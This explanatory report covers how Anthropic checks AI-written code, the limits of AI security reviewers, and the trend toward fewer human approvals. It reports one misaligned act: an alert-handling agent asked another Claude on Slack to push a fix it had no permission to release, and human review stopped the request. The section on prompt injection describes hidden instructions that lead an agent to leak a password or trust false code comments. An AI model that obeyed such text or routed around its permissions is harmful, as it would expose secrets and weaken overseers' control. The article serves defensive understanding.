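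*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports similar results from an earlier benchmark, which also used tasks based on known flaws. More than 70% of the agents' working solutions had flaws that an attacker could use. "Vibe coding" means describing what a program should do and accepting an agent's code without reading much of it.

Studies of code on GitHub give lower figures. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 files attributed to AI, in which 12.1% of the Python files had at least one detectable weakness. In *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), 98.5% of agents' pull requests that drew no discussion left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged, but that would include any pull request that fixed one vulnerability and added another.

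Even a low rate of flaws matters at Anthropic's volume. If one change in 500 added a flaw, the 2,500 changes a day that the company merged in May would have added five flaws a day. Anthropic can't rely on human reviewers to stop them all. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) examined 675 agent-written pull requests that concerned security and found that maintainers had merged many that contained flaws themselves.

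### The checks before a pull request

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, described the company's process in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (August 2026). The process starts at the design stage, when a team submits its plan to an internal web application. There, Claude compares the plan with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and suggests likely weaknesses and remedies. Claude can also look up company policies and past decisions. For the theatre, Claude might ask who is allowed to open a booking page.

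If Claude rates a launch as low risk, the team can approve its own project. This has saved the security staff a lot of time, but a wrong rating could let a risky project go ahead without their review. Clinton thinks the design review matters less than it used to, because a team can now build several prototypes in hours and no longer loses months of work if it finds a problem late.

The next safeguard is a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions that Claude reads before it writes code. When an agent finds a new type of flaw, Anthropic adds a rule to the relevant file. The theatre's file could require any page with customer data to check that the data belongs to the logged-in user.

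Some outside evidence suggests that instructions help. Wu and colleagues repeated their tasks with four of the models, not including Claude, and added one sentence asking for secure code. For three of them, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, and the best reached 46%. The added sentence did little to reduce flaws that reveal private information, so a general request for security doesn't replace a specific rule.

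However, specific rules can also make code less likely to work. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compared programs that an AI wrote with and without detailed security requirements. Among the programs that worked, 86% withstood every attack with the requirements and 65% without them. But fewer programs worked with the requirements, so the number that both worked and withstood every attack was nearly the same, 18 out of 28 with them and 17 without.

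Those figures imply that the requirements cut the number of working but insecure programs from nine to three, and raised the number that didn't work from two to seven. A team might well accept that trade-off, since its tests will usually reveal a broken program but not an insecure one. The experiment is too small to be conclusive.

At Anthropic, CLAUDE.md also included an instruction for Claude to run the /security-review command before opening a pull request. The command looks for places where an attacker could supply input, then verifies what it finds. On the booking page, the attacker controls the number in the address. Claude would need to follow that number to the database and back to the page, and notice that the code never checks that the visitor owns the booking.

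Anthropic released the command on 6 August 2025, together with an automatic version that comments on every new pull request, according to its *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* (2025). Anthropic was already using the automatic version on its own code and gave two examples of what it had caught.

In one case, an engineer had built a tool that ran a small web server on the user's own computer and was meant to accept connections only from that computer. Claude found that an attacker could get around this with DNS rebinding, in which a malicious website changes the network address behind its name so that the visitor's browser contacts the local server. The attacker could then have run code on the computer. In the other case, an attacker could have made a system for managing passwords and keys send requests on the attacker's behalf. Both programs could have worked perfectly in ordinary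 use despite these flaws. Anthropic fixed both, but it didn't report how many flaws Claude had missed.

A newer plugin reviews code while Claude is writing it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude now reviews and fixes vulnerabilities as you write code*, the plugin first looks for risky patterns and then has Claude read the whole diff after each turn. When Claude commits or pushes the code, a deeper review also covers the surrounding files.

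### The checks on the pull request and the running system

Several narrow agents then review the pull request, using information about past incidents. Clinton points out that if an attacker misleads one agent, another may catch the mistake.

Conventional scanners check the same pull request by comparing its code with known patterns. This works well for finding a password left in a file or an outdated form of encryption. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) notes that these scanners often miss broken access control. The theatre's code, for example, looks like any other code that fetches a record.

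Other tests check rules that must always hold, such as "user A can never read user B's data". The theatre could create two customer accounts and have a program try to open all of one customer's pages while logged in as the other. This would catch the flaw even if nobody had thought about the booking page. At Anthropic, these tests can also trigger extra human reviews.

Some flaws appear only when several services run together. For example, the theatre's website and its payment service might each be written on the assumption that the other checks who owns a booking. Anthropic therefore attacks a private copy of its running system with automatic scans, and hires outside testers for major launches. In August 2026 it was still introducing continuous scans carried out by an AI.

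Anthropic also tests its AI reviewers. A person must approve a new reviewer's comments until the security team trusts it, and the team tries to get malicious changes past it. Planting flaws is a good way to find out what a reviewer misses, because the team already knows what those flaws are. Clinton doesn't give the results of these tests.

Only some of these checks have a date:

| Check | What is known about its date | In use on 3 February 2026? |
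|---|---|---|
| /security-review and the automatic version | Released 6 August 2025 | Yes |
| Several review agents on a pull request | In internal use for months before March 2026 | Very probably |
| Claude's review of project designs | Among the security team's first automations | Probably |
| Conventional scanners and outside testers | No date, but long common in the industry | Probably |
| Security rules in CLAUDE.md | No date | Unclear |
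| Tests of rules about users' data | No date | Unclear |
| Plugin that reviews code as Claude writes it | Public by late May 2026 | Unclear, as staff used it too |
| Continuous AI scans of the running system | Still being introduced in August 2026 | No |

The plugin's date comes from ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Enhances Claude Code Security with a Plugin to Detect Risky Code* (2026). When Krieger called Claude a "super tough grader" that pointed out vulnerabilities, he may have meant the 2025 tools, the review agents or both.

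### More than 500 flaws in open-source software

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and said the model had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source code. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude had needed little or no prompting to find them.

Working at Anthropic, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues put Claude in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest versions of open-source projects. Claude had ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers (programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash), but no special instructions on how to use them.

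The team concentrated on memory corruption, in which a program writes data outside the space reserved for it. An attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the program. These flaws are also fairly easy to confirm, because they often crash the program, and standard tools can detect many of those that don't. Claude removed duplicates and ranked the crashes by importance. Anthropic's security researchers confirmed each flaw in the first round and wrote the fixes by hand, and outside researchers joined them as the number of flaws grew.

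Claude found a bug in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, by reading the project's history after fuzzing and reading the code had failed. The history included an old security fix, so Claude looked for other places that used the same function without the fix. It found one and built a file that crashed the program.

Claude found a bug in CGIF, a library for GIF images. The programmers had assumed that compressing an image always makes it smaller, which is nearly always true. But GIF compression builds a table of repeated patterns and has to insert an extra code to clear the table when it fills up, and these codes can make the compressed image larger than the original. Claude worked out how to make an image that grew this way and overflowed the space reserved for it. Carlini and colleagues note that tests could run every line of CGIF and still miss the bug.

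Most of the 500 flaws were probably real, given the confirmation process, but Anthropic largely assessed their seriousness itself. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, checked the three examples Anthropic had published. None seemed to have a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), and two of the fixes weren't yet in a released version. Malcolm wondered whether the maintainers thought the flaws were less important than Anthropic did.

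A project with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides better evidence that the flaws Claude finds are serious. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, and that Mozilla itself rated 14 of them as high severity. By May, Anthropic was reporting 271 Firefox flaws and thousands of severe ones in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*.

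On 20 February, Anthropic released Claude Code Security, a product for this kind of search, as a limited preview for business customers. It scans a whole codebase, tries to disprove each of its own findings, and suggests fixes that a person has to approve. Anthropic later renamed it Claude Security and opened it to all Enterprise plan customers, as *Claude Security is now in public beta* announced.

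*AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the American policy research institute CSIS, points out that such a tool reads source code and can't easily tell whether an attacker could use a flaw in the live system. The theatre's code might be sound while its database accepts connections from anywhere on the internet.

### Why finding old flaws is easier than stopping new ones

Finding 500 flaws in open-source code doesn't show how many Claude would catch in new pull requests. In the open-source work, Claude could try one approach after another, and a flaw it overlooked didn't count against it. When Claude reviews a pull request, it has to judge one particular change, and any flaw it misses may reach customers. The Anthropic team also chose flaws that are easy to confirm by crashing a program. A theatre's booking page can show somebody the wrong booking without crashing, and only a person who knows who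 may see each booking, or a test that checks this, can catch the error.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested both tasks at Airbnb, where they work. They collected flaws that the company had already confirmed and fixed. For 40 of these flaws, they identified the pull request that had introduced the flaw and asked an agent to review it. For 49, they gave the agent the code as it stood just before the fix. They didn't tell the agent what the flaw was, or whether there was one.

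| Model | Flaws found in the pull request | Flaws found in existing code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 52% | 61% |

All three models did better on existing code, though the difference for GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. The instructions probably explain part of the gap. For pull requests, Airbnb told the agents to report only flaws that the change had introduced, and to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm. For existing code, it told them to search thoroughly and gave them worked examples and a list of files to audit. A company scanning all its old code wouldn't know which files to put on such a list.

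On 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus opened no files and reported no issues, mostly because the diff was small and seemed harmless. Even a short diff can be unsafe, since a new feature flag or a one-line change to a setting can open up access to data. Opus might have looked more closely at Krieger's changes of 2,000 lines or more.

Sonnet opened many more files but sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion. In one case, both Sonnet and GPT-5.5 found code that bypassed a permission check. Sonnet described it as unconventional, while GPT-5.5 found that anyone could use it to carry out a privileged operation on behalf of any user.

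These results are only a rough guide to how well Anthropic's own reviewers perform. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used Airbnb's instructions, ran each test once, and had GPT-5.5 judge the answers, including its own. Anthropic combines several agents with other checks, and its newer models may do better. Still, a single review by a capable model can miss most of the flaws in new code.

### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

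A reviewer can also block a vulnerable change without identifying the vulnerability. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the AI reviewer CodeRabbit on 31 pull requests with known vulnerabilities. It blocked 24 but identified the vulnerability in only 16. In 14 of the pull requests, the flaw was a missing safeguard, as on the theatre's booking page. CodeRabbit blocked nine of these and identified the flaw in three.

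One pull request let users supply the ID of a saved run, but the existing code didn't check that the run belonged to the user's project. A reviewer blocked the change over a different problem, how a web page displayed secrets. If the programmer had fixed only that and merged, users could have opened other projects' data. The danger is greater when an agent handles the findings, because it may fix the wrong problem and unblock the merge before any person has thought about the change.

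CodeRabbit did worst when the evidence was outside the files that the pull request changed. It missed the flaw in all seven of those cases. CodeQL, a conventional scanner, had rules that applied to 21 of the 31 pull requests but identified none of the flaws.

Chen and colleagues built a rival tool, PRGuard, which gathers related code before it looks for flaws. Using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it found 22 of the 31 flaws, including nine of the 14 missing safeguards. The comparison may favour PRGuard, since another version of it had first found 12 of the 31.

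False alarms were less of a problem in these tests. CodeRabbit blocked none of the six safe pull requests it reviewed, and PRGuard blocked four or five out of 50, depending on the model. But *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) describes a false alarm from Claude Code, which reported a memory fault because it overlooked that another part of the program was responsible for that memory.

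### When the text an agent reads contains instructions

Agents also create a new kind of risk called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. This can work because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't always tell them apart. For example, an agent at the theatre might read a customer's complaint to find the cause of a bug. If the complaint includes a line telling AI assistants to send the payment system's password to a web address, the agent might do it.

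The instructions could also be in a web page or an outside library's documentation. According to CSIS, such attacks on coding agents often succeed, and many defences stop fewer than half of the sophisticated ones. AI reviewers are vulnerable too. An attacker could claim in a comment in the booking page's code that another service has already checked the owner, and Claude might treat this as true. A conventional scanner doesn't follow instructions in the code it reads, which is a good reason to keep using one.

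Anthropic tries to limit the damage that a misled agent can do. Its engineers and their agents work on remote virtual machines that can connect only to approved addresses. An agent there couldn't send the theatre's password straight to the attacker's server, although it might still leak the password through an approved service. Clinton says there are few such services and Anthropic monitors them.

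Network limits don't stop an agent from deliberately writing a flaw into a pull request, so reviewers still have to catch it. Anthropic also gives each agent only the permissions it needs for its job. The agent that investigates alerts can read the live system's logs, write documents and post messages, but it can't release a fix. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude on Slack, which could write code, to push a fix. The request reached human review, which stopped it. Clinton concluded that a company has to count the other agents an agent can reach as part of that agent's access.

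## What do engineers still read, decide and answer for?

Human review stopped that agent, but Anthropic relied on such review less and less during 2026. In March, its automated reviewer could comment on a pull request but not approve one. By October, the Claude Code team let some changes merge without anyone's approval and wanted most changes to need no more than one person, who could be the author. Engineers still review the riskiest code by hand, and whoever merges a change has to deal with what it breaks.

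### What people read between March and July

When Anthropic released Code Review in March, it said that approving pull requests was still up to people, according to 新智元's *388个PR全部AI操刀，180个已合并！Claude之父：程序员只剩下签字* (2026), a Chinese press report. Cat Wu described what approval involved in a conversation with Osmani at AI Codecon, a conference for programmers. The talk was probably that spring, because Wu gave the same figure for code growth as the March announcement.

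For most pull requests, the reviewer skimmed the code for obvious problems and poor design, and assumed that it worked. O'Reilly reported that the engineer who submitted the code had to understand every line an agent wrote, at least for now. Wu said this was the only way to keep out unknown security flaws and respond quickly to incidents. That rule is hard to follow when a single change takes more than six hours to read, as the theatre's 2,500 lines would.

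In July, Krieger said at the AI Engineer World's Fair that he doesn't read every line of every pull request. He thinks extra time solves only part of the problem, because a person can read 2,000 lines and still not clearly understand what changed and why. So Claude explains to him what the change is for and which tradeoffs it made. He then has Claude investigate the questions he would ask about the code.

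At the theatre, a colleague who knows how schools book might read in the explanation that Claude chose a ten-minute hold so that nobody could block seats for long. The colleague might then ask what happens to a teacher who needs twelve minutes. Claude would follow the code and find that her seats go back on sale, a fault that more than a thousand lines of tests had missed. If the explanation left out the ten-minute limit, the colleague might never think to ask.

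Krieger keeps important reviews "human-driven", meaning a person decides what to worry about and uses Claude to look into it. He checks cosmetic changes more lightly and is willing to fix them after the merge.

At the same conference, Wu and Shihipar said that the most critical parts of Claude Code have code owners, who review any change to their part by hand and must approve it. One such part is the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. Claude does the whole review for some changes to the "outer layers" of the product.

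The team chose those layers by comparing Claude's reviews with people's. Wu told Willison that people could stop reviewing certain files if Code Review was catching every issue in them. This is a sensible way to begin, but the team can only count issues that somebody noticed. Once people stop reading those files, the team can no longer make the comparison, and it may learn of a new weakness only when something breaks.

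### No person, one person or two

By October, the Claude Code team had a classifier, an AI model that sorts changes by risk, to decide how many people must approve each one. According to Wang, the number can be zero, one or two.

The theatre could sort its changes in the same way. A spelling correction on the page about wheelchair access would need no human reviewer. A button that sorts seats by price would need one, since a fault would annoy customers but do little lasting harm. A change to how the site calculates refunds would need two.

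According to paddo, a person must always review changes to certain files, however the classifier rates them. These include the code for billing and the auto-updater, and the files that control CI. A billing mistake can overcharge customers. The auto-updater installs new versions of Claude Code on users' computers, so if a change breaks it, the team may be unable to send out a fix. A bad edit to the CI files could switch off the checks that every later change depends on.

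A fixed list is useful because a classifier can misjudge a change that looks harmless. The one-line change that would have broken authentication at Anthropic looked routine, and a classifier might have labeled it that way.

These numbers can include the author, so they are less strict than they sound. Wang says the team aims to merge most pull requests with "at most one human in the loop, who can be the author". An engineer who asked Claude for a change can then be the only person who approves it. If the team counts authors the same way for riskier changes, two people means the author and one colleague. The theatre's engineer got her three-line fix merged that way, and many software teams used to require both people for every change.

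The author isn't always obvious. When an engineer runs /ship, Claude opens the pull request in her name, Osmani explains, so she is the author on record even if she typed none of the code. But Claude Tag, the agent that Anthropic's staff use in Slack, opens pull requests itself. A colleague might ask it in one sentence to make the seating plan load faster. He can fill the single place only if asking makes him the author; otherwise, somebody else has to look at the change.

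According to paddo, an agent's approval never counts as a person's on the Claude Code team. Without this rule, two agents could approve a change within minutes even when the classifier had decided that it needed two people. Agents do ask each other for help, as the agent that investigates alerts did.

To see whether the process works, the team tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long changes wait for their review. It wants these numbers to fall without a rise in reverts or incidents. If reverts or incidents do rise, Wang writes, the team has only moved people's work from reviewing code to repairing it.

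Those measures can miss damage that takes time to appear. If Claude adds a second way of calculating ticket prices to the theatre's site, nothing breaks at first and nobody reverts the change. The problem comes a year later, when an engineer changes the price of a child's ticket in one place and not the other.

A team can look for such problems by logging its automatic approvals and having a person read a random sample. If one in 50 approvals let through something a careful reviewer would have stopped, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one bad approval. If only one in 1,000 was bad, the chance would be about 10%. Sampling can therefore show that a classifier is often wrong, but it is likely to miss a rare, serious mistake.

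### "You land it, you own it"

The Claude Code team calls its rule on responsibility "You land it, you own it", where landing a change means merging it. According to O'Reilly's report of Wu's talk, the engineer behind a pull request owns it from start to finish, including any bugs that appear after release, and can't rely on colleagues to catch her mistakes.

Wu said that without this rule, junior engineers can open large numbers of pull requests and leave the senior ones "drowning in AI-generated stuff". With agents, an extra pull request takes its author almost no effort, and if a colleague has to find the bugs, that colleague does most of the work. Ownership gives the author a reason to test the code first. If a teacher loses her seats on a Saturday, the engineer who merged reserved seating has to sort it out, along with whoever is on call.

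GitHub similarly advises programmers that they are responsible for any code they commit, including code from an AI, and that they need to understand what that code does. It quotes Jon Wiggins, a machine learning engineer, who says it is his job to clean up an agent's code before his name shows up in "git blame", the record of who last changed each line.

In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) says he would now give very different advice than he did two years earlier, when he advised programmers to review every line of AI-written code. He says every change still needs some review and a person who "owns the decision" to ship it, but an agent can do much of the reading.

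Making engineers responsible for a change gives them a strong reason to be careful, but it doesn't give them more time to review it. In January, Cherny was completing about 250 pull requests a month, or about 12 per working day. In an eight-hour day with no other work, he could give each one 40 minutes, including the time to ask for it and test it. At 400 lines an hour, that is enough to read about 270 lines.

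Responsibility also gets harder to assign when agents find their own work. Wu once introduced a small bug in the way Claude Code's prompts and suggestions worked together. A colleague had set up Claude to check the feedback channel for messages that had gone unanswered for 24 hours and open pull requests for them. When Wu started on a fix, her Claude found that his had already landed one. Under the ownership rule, her colleague was presumably responsible for the fix, though Wu had introduced the bug and an agent had chosen the task.

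### Work that Claude starts on its own

Wu told Willison that by July, Claude Tag was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. Willison takes that to mean the Claude Code team. The figure is for an internal version of the tool. Staff can ask it to watch a Slack channel, open a pull request for every bug report and tag the engineer who last worked on that code, and it keeps doing this without further requests.

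The 65% is a share of pull requests, and Claude Tag's share of the code could be much smaller. Wu said that engineers still use Claude Code for the most complex tasks, working closely with it as it goes. If Claude Tag's 65 of every 100 merged pull requests averaged 50 lines and the other 35 averaged 300, Claude Tag would have written less than a quarter of the lines.

Staff give Claude this work in shared channels, where colleagues can see their requests. Wu described asking for a first version of a feature, having Claude post a recording of it, and passing the same session to a designer and then to an engineer, who finished the feature. Several people may therefore have seen the feature working before anyone looks at the code. Krieger recalled a colleague who asked Claude to look after a whole part of the codebase by watching for feedback, fixing problems and responding when another team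 changed something the code relied on.

Cherny tried something similar for maintaining Anthropic's apps. According to 新智元, he wrote on X in August that Claude had opened 388 pull requests over a few weeks, 180 of which had been merged. Claude Tag ran daily routines for six versions of the software, including the iPhone, Android and web apps, and posted its progress in a Slack channel.

The eleven chores were mostly work that engineers put off, and none involved building anything new. In one routine, Claude pressed buttons on a simulated phone until the app crashed, then found the cause and opened a pull request with the steps to reproduce it. Cherny told it to run the real app, not a stand-in. Other routines merged duplicate code, removed old feature flags and looked for tests that could never fail.

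Claude also removed code that the app no longer used. If it could prove that nothing could reach a piece of code, it deleted that code immediately. If it only suspected this, it added a line to log any use, waited a day and deleted the code if nothing had used it. A day is rather short, since the theatre's code for printing Christmas gift vouchers would look unused for most of the year.

People decided what to merge, and they merged 180 pull requests, 46% of the total. That isn't necessarily Claude's success rate, because some of the other 208 may still have been waiting for a decision. The unmerged pull requests also took people's time. Five minutes on each would add up to more than 17 hours.

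When one kind of pull request kept failing review, Cherny changed the routine that produced it and watched the results for a few days, instead of correcting each pull request. He said he next wanted to make such mechanical changes easier to merge. 新智元 points out that these changes suit an agent because the results are easy to check. Anybody can see whether an app still crashes, but there is no such test for whether a design is too complicated.

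### Claude Ship

On 23 November, Anthropic began offering business customers a similar arrangement called Claude Ship, which combines Code Review with two new agents, both in beta. PR Steward deals with failing checks, conflicts and comments, much as the /ship command does. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* that it also explains what it changed and how to undo it after each push. PR Steward can't approve or merge anything. The other agent, Claude Approvals, can approve changes if the customer's policy allows it.

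Pogorelec describes how one of Anthropic's own changes was reviewed. A customer had misread the documentation for a tool that reports usage data. A product manager asked Claude Tag whether anyone was already working on a correction, and Claude Tag opened a pull request with a corrected version. Code Review found no blocking problems, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals passed it, and the correction was merged that evening. A light process suited this change because a mistake in the text would have been easy to correct.

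The policy is a file in the customer's repository. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for the new agent, explains that each rule names some files and sets how many people, or "seats", a change to them needs. A rule can also depend on facts such as the length of the change or who opened it, or on a model's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. If several rules apply, the strictest one counts.

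A customer can also choose whether the author fills a seat, according to Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, the product page. That choice matters as much as the number of seats:

| Seats | Does the author count? | Who else must approve? |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no difference | Nobody |
| 1 | Yes | Nobody |
| 1 | No | One colleague |
| 2 | Yes | One colleague |
| 2 | No | Two colleagues |

With no seats, a bot's pull request can merge before a person has looked at it. The documentation describes less obvious ways this can happen. Claude Approvals can block a merge only if the customer makes it a required check on GitHub. If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's approval can meet that requirement. A customer who wants the Claude Code team's rule on agents' approvals therefore has to set it up.

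Claude can also approve an unreviewed change, because a rule that lets it approve changes doesn't start Code Review. To prevent this, a customer has to write the rule so that Claude approves only after Code Review passes. A theatre that overlooked this might believe two systems had checked its refund code for bugs when neither had.

Anyone who can merge a policy file can turn on Claude Approvals. Claude reads the policy from the shared code, so a pull request that loosens the rules is still reviewed under the old ones. Once it is merged, the looser rules apply to every later change. The theatre would be wise to start with a rule that changes to the policy need two people.

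Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and recommends that most customers begin in observe mode, in which Claude posts its decision but approves nothing. If its decisions match those of the customer's reviewers, the customer can start enforcing Claude's. But agreement is weak evidence if the reviewers only skim long changes before approving them, because Claude can then match them perfectly without reviewing carefully either.

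Customers can still require a person to approve every change. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop*, part of a training course, describes a set-up in which a code owner must approve a pull request, whatever Claude finds.

### Does anyone need to understand the code?

Wang says code review is for both finding problems and building a shared understanding of the code across the team. The tests, agents and approval tiers are mostly for finding problems. When people read less of each other's code, they learn less about it.

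The Claude Code team accepts part of that loss. InfoQ reports that, in its October article, the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. A mental model is a working idea of how the parts fit together, good enough to predict what a change will do. *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous blog post, says the team also thinks nobody needs a complete one, and objects to that claim.

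Nobody fully understands a large program, even when people write all of it, and Wang writes that reading every line is close to impossible at Anthropic's pace. Wang also thinks that whether a person has read the code is a poor guide to whether it is safe. It is more useful to ask what could go wrong and which check would catch it. A database rule, for example, is a better check than a tired reader for the bug in which two customers buy seat B12 at the same moment.

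Instead of keeping a complete mental model of the code, engineers ask Claude about the part they need. They used to start by asking who had made a change, because that person could explain it. Since Claude now helps with every pull request, Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* recommends that engineers first work out why they are asking. They may need the cause of a fault, the reason for a decision or an expert to answer a customer. The paper recommends that they then ask Claude and consider whether it can answer directly.

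Asking Claude is often better than asking a colleague, who may have left the company or forgotten why he chose a value such as ten minutes. Claude can quickly search the code and the discussion around it.

Conor Bronsdon, who writes a newsletter about AI, goes much further. He says he no longer reads code and that other programmers should stop too, because reading it slows down their agents. In *My Robot Army* (Bronsdon, 2026), he has agents produce evidence that the code works, has a second model check that evidence, and asks about the exceptions. He exempts critical systems, where a failure could kill people.

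Critics can object that somebody used to understand each part of a program, usually because a person had to write it, even if nobody understood the whole. If Claude writes and reviews the reserved seating feature for the theatre's site, and the engineer reads only a summary, there may be a part of the site that nobody has ever understood.

That makes accountability weaker. The engineer answers for reserved seating, but she has to ask Claude whether it is safe to sell 2,000 tickets through it tonight. As claudenews points out, Claude then both writes the code and explains it, so the team needs a way to notice when Claude is confidently wrong. Its explanation can repeat the misunderstanding in the code, as its tests did. The engineer can partly protect herself by asking for evidence she can check, such as a trial booking that lasts twelve minutes.

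Problems with skill develop more slowly. Krieger's way of reviewing depends on knowing which questions to ask, which he learned over many years of writing and running software. A junior engineer who has only read summaries may not think to ask about a slow customer or a failed payment. Wu advises junior engineers to ask Claude Code all their basic questions about the codebase, have a senior engineer check the answers, and then add whatever was missing to Claude's instruction file. This could teach people faster than reading diffs did, as long as the senior engineers still know the code well enough to correct the answers.

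The case for understanding the code is strongest in emergencies, and Wu herself gave quick response to incidents as a reason to know every line. Many incidents don't require it, because an engineer can switch off a feature flag without knowing why the code failed. But suppose the theatre has sold 300 seats twice by Friday evening. Even with the new page switched off, somebody has to work out which bookings are valid and whether any refunds have already gone out.

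An engineer who knows the code can start immediately. Otherwise, she can ask Claude, which may well find the answer in minutes. If the answer is wrong or Claude is unavailable, she has to read 2,500 unfamiliar lines while the audience arrives. The Claude Code team has a particular reason to plan for this, because a Claude outage could both break the team's product and take away the tool they use to understand the code.

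How well a team needs to understand its code depends on what the software does. Osmani thinks the same advice can't suit both a side project that only a dozen people will ever run and a ten-year-old system that a company depends on. Many of Krieger's experiments in Labs are closer to the side project.

The Claude Code team's rules come close to a reasonable answer. Code owners still review the core by hand, so at least one person should understand each critical part, and nobody needs to study a spelling fix. The rules are weakest for the code in between, where the only person involved may be an author who has read a summary. Before the author merges, a colleague could ask her to explain without Claude's help how the code behaves, such as what happens to a seat after ten minutes.

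## Has the quality of the code held up?

Between June and September 2026, the share of merged changes that the Claude Code team reverted fell by more than 40%, even though people were reviewing less of the code. This is Anthropic's best evidence that quality has held up. But the total number of reverts may have risen, and a revert rate doesn't capture many kinds of fault. In March, a bug that made Claude Code forgetful for two weeks got past human reviewers, automated reviewers, tests and staff use.

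### What Anthropic's staff think of the code

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. In late 2025, many of its staff thought Claude's code was harder to build on than people's code, but by mid-2026 they thought it was about as good. Anthropic says there isn't full consensus and doesn't report how many people hold each view. In a highlighted summary, it leaves out the disagreement and presents the improvement as fact.

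Staff opinion is useful here because no test can measure whether the next engineer will understand a piece of code. However, comparing Claude's code with human code gets harder as Claude writes more. By May, people were typing so little of Anthropic's new code that an engineer would mostly have been comparing Claude's work with older code or her memory of it.

Anthropic uses records of Claude Code sessions to show that the code works. A separate Claude judges a session successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections. The success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one example, an engineer asked Claude to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work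 would normally have taken two or three days.

This measure covers only what happens during the session. If the theatre's engineer accepted the reserved seating code without a correction, the session would count as a success, even if a teacher lost her seats a month later. Corrections can fall because Claude makes fewer mistakes or because people look less closely.

### A third of the bugs behind past incidents

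Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on old changes, looking at bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. Anthropic concluded that running the reviewer on every change would have stopped about a third of those bugs from reaching users. It doesn't say how many incidents it examined, what period they came from or how many false alarms the reviewer raised.

This is the closest Anthropic has come to publishing the share of bugs that its reviewer finds. The bugs are probably harder to find than average, since each had already got past whatever tests and reviews existed at the time. Catching a third of them would be an improvement, though the other two thirds would still have reached users.

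Automated review alone can't offset the growth in the amount of code Anthropic merges. If bugs increase in line with code, catching a third of those that now escape makes up for a 50% increase in code. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as many lines as in 2024. With no other improvements, more than five times as many bugs would still get through. Anthropic has also improved its tests and models, so the actual increase in bugs should be smaller.

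The result also depends on engineers acting on what the reviewer finds. Anthropic describes the bugs as its engineers' mistakes. If people wrote most of that code, the test provides little evidence of how well Claude catches its own mistakes.

### Twice the changes and 0.6 times the revert rate

Wang reports that merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled from June to September, while the share reverted fell by over 40%. The article doesn't give the starting revert rate.

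Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 5% of them, or 50, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, or 60. The share reverted would have fallen by 40%, but the number of reverts would have risen by 20%. With exactly twice as many changes, the share would have to fall by half to keep the number of reverts the same. Since the published figures are "more than" double and "more than" 40%, the actual number could have risen or fallen.

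An engineer deciding how far to trust the next change needs to know what share of changes break the program. Customers care more about the total number of failures, because they notice when the program breaks but not how many changes went well in between.

The share can also fall without any improvement in the team's ordinary work. Suppose that in September the team merged 1,000 ordinary changes and reverted 50, as in June, but also merged 1,000 small chores, such as removing old feature flags, and reverted 10 of those. That makes 60 reverts in 2,000 changes, or 3%, as in the example above. Something like this may have happened, since Cherny's maintenance routines, which 新智元 reported on in August, were producing such chores that summer. Splitting large changes into smaller ones could have a similar effect.

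A revert rate also doesn't count faults that engineers repair in other ways. If the theatre's engineer discovers that school parties are losing their seats, she can merge a second change that holds the seats for longer. The number of reverts then stays the same while the number of merged changes goes up by one, so the revert rate falls. Switching off the feature flag instead may not count as a revert either. Agents make repairs quick to write, which could encourage engineers to repair faults more often instead of reverting the change.

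Other faults are too recent for anybody to have noticed them. When Wang's article appeared on 15 October, changes merged at the end of June had been in the code for three and a half months, and those merged at the end of September for only two weeks. The comparison therefore unfairly favors September unless the team counted reverts over the same length of time for both.

In the team's favour, it has invested heavily in making mistakes quick and easy to undo, which should make engineers more willing to revert changes and so push the revert rate up. A study by He and colleagues also found no rise in the share of changes reverted at a company where output had grown sharply too. The Claude Code team seems to have cut back human review without a surge in obvious failures.

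That conclusion applies only to Claude Code, which has its own repositories for the terminal program and the desktop, web and mobile apps. The revert figures don't cover Anthropic's monorepo, where merges grew much faster.

### The bug that made Claude Code forget

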